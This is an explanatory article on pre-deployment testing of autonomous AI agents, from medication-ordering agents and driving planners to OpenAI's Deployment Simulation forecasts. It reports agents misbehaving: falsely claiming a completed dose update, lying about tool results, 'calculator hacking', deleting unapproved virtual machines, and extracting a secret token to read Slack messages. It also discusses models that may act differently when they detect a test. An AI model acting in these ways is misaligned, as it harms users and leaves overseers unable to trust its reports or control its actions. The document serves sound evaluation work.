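# Testing autonomous AI decision-making before high-stakes use

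## What is tested, and how it differs from testing software and predictive models

Testing an autonomous AI system means gathering evidence, before the system is used, about how it will choose and carry out actions when no person approves each one. Such a system, called an *agent*, observes a situation, chooses actions and carries them out, usually over many steps. Examples include driverless cars, trading programs, military drones and software agents built on language models. People who test agents borrow established methods that engineers use to test conventional software and statisticians use to test predictive models. They run into problems where those methods assume that the system follows written rules or that its outputs don't affect the world.

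An agent on a hospital ward might schedule and adjust medication orders. If it finds low potassium in a patient's latest blood test, it orders a replacement dose, books a repeat test for the next morning and changes the order when the new result arrives. The agent is an adviser if a pharmacist confirms every order before it reaches a nurse. It works under *autonomous conditions* if no person approves each action before it takes effect. Someone may still review a sample of orders the next day, after the patients have had their doses.

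A use is *high-stakes* when mistakes lead to the loss of life, health, money or security. The ward agent's use qualifies because too much potassium can stop a heart, but using the same software to reorder hand cream would not. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) puts the required failure rate for safety-critical systems on the order of 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or about one failure in 11,000 years of continuous running, and adds that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee a rate anywhere near that low.

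### The system under test

A language model by itself produces text. Before it can order potassium, someone has to connect it to the record system, write instructions that contain the hospital's dosing protocol, and decide which drugs it may order and what happens when the record server stops responding. The *decision framework* is the model together with its instructions, rules, tools, permissions and fallback behaviour. Engineers call the parts around the model the *harness* or *scaffold*. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents, evaluates a system made up of a model, a harness and an environment, and treats safety as a property of the model operating through one particular harness in one particular environment.

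Changing the harness while keeping the same model can change results considerably. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the older GPT-4o scored 23.2% on software-engineering tasks in a harness called SWE-agent and 38.8% in one called Agentless. The much stronger Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6% across three harnesses, and part of that gap may come from the difference between the two model versions. These figures come from separate reports, so they are a rough guide. *When Agents Fail* (2026) systematically paired models with harnesses and found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on the same benchmark.

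Safety results also change with the scaffold around the model. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested the same six models on largely the same items, both directly and through three scaffolds. Each scaffold adds its own internal prompts, so any difference in results reflects the scaffold and its prompts together. An earlier study cited in the paper covered 750 tasks for embodied agents, such as robots, and found that the agent's architecture affected safety more than the choice of model did. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) concludes that a safety test of the base model does not count as a safety test of the agent, and that developers should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions, tools or orchestration logic change. The researchers do not yet know which parts of the scaffold cause the shifts, so developers cannot safely skip the test after even a small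 change to it.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a small case in which both the model and the harness affected the outcome. The task was to update a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but the request left out the new dose. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small and fairly old model, began by trying to submit a change without reading any document, and ended by reporting that the patient was now on 1,500 mg twice a day. After further training for safety, the same model asked the user for the missing dose. It also proposed a valid action in that second attempt, but the action never ran because the model used the phrase "Final Answer", which the harness treats as the end of the session.

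### What conventional software tests rely on

A conventional program might calculate the maximum daily dose of a drug from a patient's weight and kidney function. A written specification gives the formula, so a tester can enter 70 kg and a normal kidney value and compare the output with the number the formula requires. The same input always gives the same output. A coverage tool lists the lines of code that no test has run. Whenever a programmer changes the code, the old tests run again as *regression tests* to catch anything the change broke. Testers can rely less on all of these aids when they test the ward agent.

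Hospital protocols cover the ordinary patient with low potassium, but they rarely settle what to do for one who also has failing kidneys, took a diuretic this morning and is due to go home at noon. No programmer has written out the agent's behaviour for that case either. Its behaviour comes from training data and a page or two of instructions. The hospital can, however, write down a set of goals. Sifakis divides an agent's goals into those it must maintain at all times, such as keeping every dose below a safe maximum, and those it must reach, such as bringing the potassium back into range. A specification needs both kinds, because an agent that never orders anything would keep every dose limit but leave the patient untreated.

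Then there has to be a way to decide whether a given order was correct, which is called a *test oracle*. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define the *test oracle problem* as the challenge of telling the desired behaviour for an input from potentially incorrect behaviour, and note that without an automated oracle a person has to judge. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that the problem is worse for agents because correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued". For example, one larger dose of potassium or two smaller ones may both be appropriate. A test that accepts only one of these would wrongly fail a sound agent that ordered the other, but a test loose enough to accept both may also let a bad order through.

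*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks that an agent carries out on a test server holding the de-identified records of 100 patients. The benchmark compares answers to look-up questions with reference answers and checks clinical orders against rules. The rules work for orders with one clearly correct form, but they don't show whether the agent looked at the kidney results before placing an order. Only three of the 300 tasks call for a medication order, so the study added 15 potassium and magnesium tasks to examine more medication errors.

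The final output can also mislead. In the metformin case, the agent reported a successful update in its closing message, and the mistake appeared only in the *trajectory*, the step-by-step record of reasoning, tool calls and results. Huo and colleagues want automated tests to check trajectories as well as outcomes, which few testing tools support so far. They also recommend partial oracles from older software practice. One is *metamorphic testing*, in which a tester who does not know the right answer checks a relation between two answers. For example, if the record gives the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, correctly labelled, the dose should stay the same. Such checks catch real faults, but an agent that is wrong in the same way both times will pass.

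Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so a test can pass in one run and fail in the next with no change to the system. Testers therefore also need to measure consistency over repeated runs. This randomness makes regression testing less reliable, since a new failure after an update may be due to chance. Updates are also harder to isolate. A programmer can usually edit the dose formula without changing the scheduling code, whereas retraining a neural network adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once.

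In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured the damage in *driving planners*, the components that choose a self-driving car's path. They trained a planner to stand in for a deployed one, then updated it with further driving logs, one group of scenarios at a time. The original planner passed 32 of 56 simulated test scenarios. After one series of updates to all its weights, the planner failed 19 of those 32 and passed only four that the original had failed.

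### Why running every line, or every neuron, proves little

Software testers measure code coverage because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line that it never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a program whose bug is in a branch that runs for only one input value. Random tests would almost never hit that value, but a coverage report would show that the branch had not run. In a neural network, by contrast, every input passes through the same few routines of multiplication, addition and thresholding, and the differences in behaviour come from millions or billions of learned numbers. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues examined, a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code.

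Pei and colleagues' remedy was *neuron coverage*, the share of all neurons whose output rises above a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. The single inputs that ran all of the code covered under 10% of the neurons. Pei and colleagues then built a search that altered inputs both to raise coverage and to make several networks for the same task disagree. Disagreement served as the oracle, since at least one of the networks had to be wrong. The search found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left on a photograph of a road, but turned right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

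Coverage's contribution to that success is doubtful. Pei and colleagues warned that high coverage alone may not reveal many errors. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) retrained networks on inputs that raised coverage and, separately, on inputs that left it unchanged, and found no significant difference in the quality of the resulting models. It also confirmed that methods that follow the network's gradients uncover defects more effectively than coverage-driven methods.

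Coverage has worked no better for language models. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five transformer models (the architecture behind current language models). Inputs that cause errors raised coverage, but so did inputs that were merely noisy, and the difference was only 0.32%. Coverage mostly reflects whether an input is new. It was better at distinguishing varied test sets from narrow ones, succeeding in 26 of 33 configurations for variety in the distribution of inputs and 30 of 33 for variety in their categories. Low coverage can therefore still indicate that the test cases are too alike. The models came from families such as BERT and GPT-2, which are tiny by 2026 standards, but size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. During tests of the ward agent, neurons that respond to kidney results and neurons that respond to potassium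 may all fire many times, on different patients, without the agent ever facing a patient who has both problems.

Huo and colleagues report that there is no accepted standard for when a test suite for agents is large or varied enough. Teams instead use lists of edge cases, samples of trajectories and their own failure thresholds. In the open-source agent projects that Huo and colleagues cite, only about 7–8% of tests address non-functional requirements such as security, privacy and resilience to faults.

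Developers can measure test coverage by situation instead of by code, but they first have to state an *operating domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For a car, these are types of road, speeds and weather. For the ward agent, they might be adult inpatients, a list of permitted drugs, one particular record system and a fixed set of tools. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed testing specialists at nine autonomous-driving companies in six countries and found that the operating domain helps determine what evidence they try to collect.

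A test result is no evidence of how a system performs outside the domain, so good performance on adults doesn't show how it will perform on children. Within the domain, the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For example, ten conditions that are each present or absent make 1,024 kinds of patient. The description of the domain also leaves out anything the people who wrote it did not think of.

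### Why a held-out test set is not enough

Suppose the hospital also has a model that only predicts, from today's record, whether a patient's potassium will be low tomorrow. Its developers set aside several thousand past records during training, run the finished model on them and count the errors. This *held-out test set* gives a fair estimate of the error rate in use only if its cases are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as the cases on the ward. Hospitals change, so the second condition never holds exactly, but the model doesn't add to that change if nobody acts on its predictions.

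An agent's normal operation breaks the assumption that its inputs don't depend on its earlier decisions. A treatment it orders on Monday changes Tuesday's blood result, which is its next input. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how much this can degrade performance in imitation learning, where a model learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions.

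Let a task last T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Take the situations that the expert gets into while doing the task, and let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert there. A held-out set of expert recordings measures exactly this ε. Ross and Bagnell proved that

learner's expected total cost ≤ expert's expected total cost + T²ε.

If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra loss would be at most Tε. The bound grows with T² because mistakes can lead the learner into situations the expert never entered, which its training did not cover. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) contains an informal version of the argument. The chance that the first error comes at step t is ε(1−ε)^(t−1). If the learner never recovers, it incurs the full loss on each of the remaining T−t+1 steps. Multiplying this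 loss by the chance of a first error at t, and summing over all t, gives roughly εT²/2 when ε is small.

If a learner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making its first error at each step, and gets every step wrong after that, it gets about 4.9 of 100 steps wrong on average, compared with 0.1 if errors did not spread. Over 200 steps, the averages rise to about 19 and 0.2.

The theorem requires each step's cost to stay between 0 and 1 and an ε that does not undercount disagreements with the expert. The 2020 paper's version also requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation. The theorem does not assume that the learner can recover from mistakes, so the bound describes a worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to constructed problems where this worst case occurs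 and the extra cost grows with the square of T. Because T steps can never cost more than T, the bound stops being informative once ε reaches 1/T. For example, at a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound allows every step to go wrong.

Ross and colleagues also give conditions under which the extra cost can grow more slowly. If ε is measured in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. When the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the bound again grows with the square of T. On the ward, u is small for a forgotten dose that the next round can make up, and as large as possible for a fatal overdose.

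Developers of current agents combine imitation with other kinds of training, so T²ε does not predict how often such an agent will fail. But an agent may still agree with clinicians 99.9% of the time on the clinicians' past cases and do much worse on the cases that its own orders create.

People often use a simpler calculation instead. If an agent is right at each step with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the chance of completing a 100-step task without an error is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Huo and colleagues note that agents often take more than 40 steps to resolve an issue in a software project; at the same reliability, 67% of 40-step tasks would be free of error. The share of tasks that end well is often higher than the share without an error, because agents can reread a record, see that an order failed and correct it. If the agent or its safeguards repair half of all errors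 before they do harm, 61% of 100-step tasks finish without a lasting error, and if they repair nine in ten, 90% do.

The 37% figure is also too pessimistic when errors cluster. If most errors fall on a few difficult patients, more of the other tasks are free of errors at the same average error rate. None of this helps when an action can't be undone, and it helps little when an error stays hidden. Huo and colleagues describe wrong decisions at step 7 that become visible only around step 50, after many later decisions have built on them.

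### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

To measure errors in the situations that an agent brings about, testers need an environment that responds to it. A *closed-loop test* provides one, because the agent's actions change what it faces next. In an *open-loop test*, the agent responds to recorded situations that its answers can't change. Open-loop tests are cheap, quick and repeatable, but *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) showed that they may not rank driving systems in the same order as closed-loop tests.

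They used nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving, and scored planners from 0 to 100 on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each. The open-loop score reflects how closely a planner's proposed path for the next eight seconds matches the path the human driver took. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives the simulated car, and the score depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress, speed limits and comfort. The closed-loop figures below are from the version in which other vehicles react.

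| Planner | How it chooses a path | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | Small neural network that sees only the centre line of the route and the car's own recent motion | 86 | 54 |
| IDM | Car-following rule more than twenty years old | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 rule-based candidate paths and takes the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | PDM-Closed, with a learned correction to the later part of the path | 84 | 92 |

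The best open-loop score in the table belongs to a planner that receives no information about other traffic. Dauner and colleagues illustrate the reversal with one scene. IDM picks a different lane from the human driver, which greatly lowers its open-loop score, but it stays safely on the road. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane well, but once it controls the car, it extrapolates its own small errors and eventually leaves the road, which is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's analysis.

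PDM-Hybrid scores well on both tests because its learned correction changes only the part of the planned path after the first two seconds, which the simulator's controller doesn't use. The correction therefore raises the open-loop score without changing the driving. PDM-Closed scores 92 partly because its internal scoring function closely resembles the benchmark's.

More recently, Li and colleagues found the same disagreement when they scored versions of a single planner both ways, so differences between designs cannot explain it. The updated planner had a lower open-loop error than the original in 6 of 12 runs but a worse closed-loop score in all 12. In one run, the average distance from the human path fell from 3.56 to 3.25 metres, while the closed-loop score, here on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.53 to 0.45. A team that relied on the open-loop figure would have released that update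 as an improvement. The closed-loop panel was small, and some of the individual drops are within its margin of error. Li and colleagues show that the reversal can happen but make no claim about how often.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published scores across different systems. Distance from the human path had no reliable relation to closed-loop driving (a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would mean perfect prediction). A newer open-loop score, which checks whether the planned path would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best collision record of the eight in the open-loop test but came fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. The exact correlation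 is uncertain because there were only eight systems, with different sensors and training data, but it is plausible that open-loop tests predict closed-loop driving better when they score the consequences of a planned path rather than its resemblance to a human's.

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, fall in between. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared three levels of open-loop skill with closed-loop driving and found correlations ranging from 0.66 for the most basic level down to 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

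*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, traces the disagreement to four causes. Open-loop tests keep the system in situations that the expert reached, penalise valid alternatives to the expert's choice, and usually leave out how other road users would react. The fourth cause is that closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator, which Dauner and colleagues' figures may illustrate. The human driver's recorded path, replayed exactly, scored 94 when the surrounding traffic also followed its recording and 80 when the traffic was simulated to react, though the human was presumably driving no worse.

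The distinction between open-loop and closed-loop tests also applies in hospitals, where a test can look more closed-loop than it is. MedAgentBench lets an agent choose which records to read, and those choices determine what it sees next. But the test is open-loop for the decisions that could hurt a patient, because the test server acknowledges each order without saving it. If an agent orders potassium and then checks the patient's chart, it won't find the order, and no later blood result will reflect the dose.

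### From replay to limited autonomous use

Developers rarely go straight from a simulator to full release. The usual environments are listed below, in rough order of how much the agent's actions can affect.

| Environment | What the agent's actions change | The ward agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing; the recorded case runs on as it did | Past admissions, with the agent's orders set beside the clinicians' |
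| Simulation | A simulated world | A model patient whose potassium responds to each dose |
| Real hardware or staging system | Real equipment or software, with the public kept out of reach | A copy of the hospital's record system with invented patients |
| Shadow test | Nothing; the agent decides on live cases and nobody acts on its decisions | Orders for today's patients that go only to a log |
| Supervised use | The real world, after a person approves | A pharmacist confirms each order |
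| Limited autonomous use | The real world, within a narrow operating domain | Potassium tablets up to a fixed dose, for adults with healthy kidneys, on one ward |

The nine specialists whom Song and colleagues interviewed use simulation for large numbers of scenarios and for rare or dangerous ones. Simulation does not reveal hardware failures or communication delays, so they connect the software to real components, then to a whole vehicle, and then test on a closed track and public roads. They said teams return to earlier environments as the software changes and new scenarios come up. Most of the specialists came from the researchers' own contacts, so their practices may not be typical of the industry. For software agents, Huo and colleagues recommend a staging system as close to the real one as possible, where testers check the agent's final answer and the files, database entries and calls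 to outside services it leaves behind.

The table does not run steadily from open loop to closed. A shadow test, which doctors call a silent trial, involves real patients and real time pressure, but it is open-loop because the clinicians' orders, not the agent's, determine the next day's blood results. Supervised use only partly closes the loop, because the pharmacist stops orders that look wrong. The agent therefore seldom has to deal with the results of its worst decisions, and its record under supervision may make it look better than it is. In limited autonomous use, those decisions reach patients for the first time, so the first operating domain should be limited to decisions where the ward can catch and reverse any mistakes.

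## The case for measuring failure rates in representative conditions

An organisation that releases an agent accepts that the agent will sometimes fail, but it can't judge whether the failures are tolerable without estimating how many there will be. People who favour measuring failure rates want testers to draw their cases from real use, in the same proportions. They also want testers to forecast how often each kind of failure will occur after release, and later check the forecast against what happened.

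Suppose testers try the ward agent on 200 difficult cases from the hospital's incident reports, and it places a harmful order in 20 of them. The hospital can't use this 10% failure rate to estimate how many harmful orders to expect in a month, because nobody knows how often such cases come up or how the agent does on the others. If the agent instead gets 15 orders wrong in a random sample of 5,000 past decisions, and the ward makes 20,000 such decisions a month, the hospital can expect about 60 wrong orders a month and compare that number with its clinicians' record.

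Williams, Sheahan and colleagues apply this reasoning to OpenAI's language models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They argue that the usual safety tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave in use. Test writers can't anticipate every use that might provoke misbehaviour, and they deliberately pick prompts that are likely to provoke it. Models also often recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently because of it. In June 2026 the team published an alternative, Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations using the model being considered for release.

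### How Deployment Simulation works

The procedure has five steps.

1. Testers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest. The part they keep is the *prefix*.
2. The candidate model writes the next response to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
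4. Testers add any important discoveries to their list of known misbehaviours and fix a grading prompt for each item. Another language model applies these prompts, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. If the company releases the candidate, testers run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the two rates. They also repeat the audit, in case a new kind of misbehaviour has appeared.

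Sheahan (2026) writes in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* that some failures arise only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use, which is a reason for the second audit.

Williams and colleagues write r_c(X → Y) for the forecast rate of misbehaviour c when candidate X continues conversations taken from model Y, and r_c(X) for the real rate after X's release. So r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2) is the forecast for GPT-5.4, made from conversations that people had with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The gap between two rates r₁ and r₂ is a factor,

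error = max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁),

which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000 responses, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. A count of zero could make the factor infinite, so the team replaces K failures in N responses with (K + ½)/(N + 1). No failures in 100,000 responses then becomes about 0.5 in 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models from August 2025 to March 2026, all from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, outside developers' programs, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the sample represents only part of real use. The study tracked 20 categories of behaviour: eleven are kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception,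 such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### How good the forecasts were

The team publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts. Knowledge of the outcomes can't have influenced these forecasts, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model. The forecasts for earlier models are retrospective.

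A forecast can be useful even if it shows only whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's predictions of direction with those from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers only forbidden content. Over three releases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, for example, responses that helped with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a fall, but the failure rate on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Such prompts are a small and unusual part of real use, and a model can get worse on them while it improves on everything else.

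Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the failure rate stayed at zero across releases, and the team counted each tie as a miss. This is a real weakness, since a test that every model passes can't show a trend. But without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven, a much less striking gap. When small changes count too, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

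Forecasting the rates themselves is harder. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged responses per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
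| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 pairs of misbehaviour category and model release, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easy to achieve here, because some misbehaviours are always about a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast will reflect that. On the published figures for GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, while using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast gives about 0.87.

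The team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption of unchanged rates. It scored a forecast q against K flagged responses in a sample of N with

−[K ln q + (N − K) ln(1 − q)] / N,

which is lower the more probable the forecast made the observed count. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, and the statistical test gave no support to the hypothesis (p = 0.66). Heavy losses on invented facts and calculator hacking outweighed a large gain on lying about tools.

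Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed. In eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only categories where the old rate is off by at least a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

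The simulation scored better than rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat that as confirmation, because it corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made entirely before release, scored better in seven of nine categories, but with p = 0.13.

The study's largest forecasting error was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming the old rate would continue would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of 3.2. The forecast had predicted that the rate would fall sharply, but it roughly tripled.

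The same behaviour also provides the main evidence for the audit step. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later ran it on a simulated release of that model. The team knows of no other significant new misbehaviour in ChatGPT over the period. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that finding one fairly common behaviour in retrospect is limited evidence that an audit would find the next one.

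### Separating a faulty simulation from a change in use

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations after release. The model and the usage then match reality, so any remaining gap comes from the simulated environment. For each category,

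r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total forecast error. The first factor on the right is the part due to different prefixes, and the second is the part due to the environment. If the change in prefixes halves the estimate and the environment doubles it, the two factors cancel and the forecast looks perfect by accident.

In the categories with the worst forecasts, the simulated environment caused most of the error. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated responses with different software from what ChatGPT runs on, which it has since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict how people's habits will change.

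But the repairs haven't removed the problem. In its system card (the safety report published with a model) for GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared real GPT-5.5 conversations with a simulation of GPT-5.5 on the same traffic. The median error was still a factor of 1.5, and chance could not explain several of the larger gaps. A developer can run this check on its current model before releasing the next one, to learn roughly how far to trust the forecast for the next one.

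Usage changes even while a model stays in service. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also updated the models' instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long window to cover seasonal variation, but now think the most recent ones might have worked better.

### Simulating the tools that an agent uses

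The chat version is an open-loop test, meaning it stops after the candidate model's first response. That isn't enough to test a coding agent, which may call tools hundreds of times during a task and get results that depend on files, servers and its own earlier actions. Testers can rarely recreate all of these conditions, and connecting an unreleased model to live systems could leak data or delete someone's work.

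Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They started from about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, when it ran on GPT-5.4. The newer GPT-5.5 redid the final turn of each task, and GPT-5.4 supplied the response to each tool call, which makes the test closed-loop within that turn.

To measure realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared opening of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge had to pick the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated ending half the time. With a basic simulator it chose the simulated ending in only 11.6% of pairs. The figure rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had:

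- the original run, so that it could give the same answer to the same call and reproduce faults such as a service outage, which often provoke misbehaviour;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run the agent's commands;
- a searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them;
- read-only access to network services.

Each of these helped alone, and they helped more together. The original run is less useful when the new agent takes a very different route from the old one, which is also when a forecast would be most valuable.

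The 49.5% figure shows that one judge could not pick out the simulated runs, but not that the simulated tools responded as the real ones would have. The team had also tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the result may partly reflect that particular judge. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs of GPT-5.6 Sol passed as real 42% of the time, and those of the newer GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. The misbehaviour rates are more direct evidence. When GPT-5.4 redid its own tasks with simulated tools, its rates were within the margin of error of those in the real runs.

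OpenAI now uses the agent version in its release decisions, and one of its forecasts was roughly accurate. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company simulated its use by employees and forecast more "severity 3" actions, which a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, than with GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use then showed increases similar in size to those forecast, though the absolute rate stayed low. In one real case, a user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and may have destroyed unsaved work.

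OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or 0.063% of tasks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 on the same tasks. The difference is too large to be due to chance. But Astra searched for passwords and access keys more often than Sol did, so a hospital or bank mainly worried about stolen credentials would need the figures for each category as well as the total. In one simulated task, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without explicit permission.

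### Whether models recognise the simulation

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested, could distort all of these rates if models behave better when they suspect a test. Replayed conversations should contain few signs of a test, because real users wrote them. Williams and colleagues checked this by asking a separate instance of GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. In each of six groups of standard tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% as tests. The classifier relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

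A model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, so the team also searched the models' written reasoning for thoughts about graders or oversight. Such thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 0.8% to 76% in the standard tests.

These results support testing with real conversations rather than invented ones, but they don't show that random sampling is better than choosing difficult cases. OpenAI notes that many of its traditional tests also use real prompts and don't have this problem. A developer that cares only about evaluation awareness could therefore keep its difficult prompts, as long as they come from users.

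Simulated traffic also matched real traffic less closely in the later test with coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original runs, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, but a search of written reasoning can't detect suspicions a model doesn't write down.

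### A version for outside testers

Only a developer has its users' private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment as it stands. The team therefore tried WildChat, a public set of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication. The team had three GPT-5-series models rewrite the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts made this way were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

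Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. WildChat conversations reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote them. But the errors varied widely, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error on deceptive and similar behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

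The substitute, WildChat, works worst for testing agents. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agents, such as lying about tools or misreporting finished work, estimation errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and some consist of a single greeting. An outside tester could use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot will produce hateful content, but not how often a coding agent will delete the wrong files.

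Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that appeared in both, the ranking agreed almost perfectly with one from Petri, an automated testing tool made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic. They caution that the judge may favour OpenAI's models because it is "marking its own homework". They are also unsure what the agreement means, because Petri targets severe misbehaviour such as deception and sabotage of oversight, but common faults such as failing to admit uncertainty may drive both rankings.

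### Where the approach runs short

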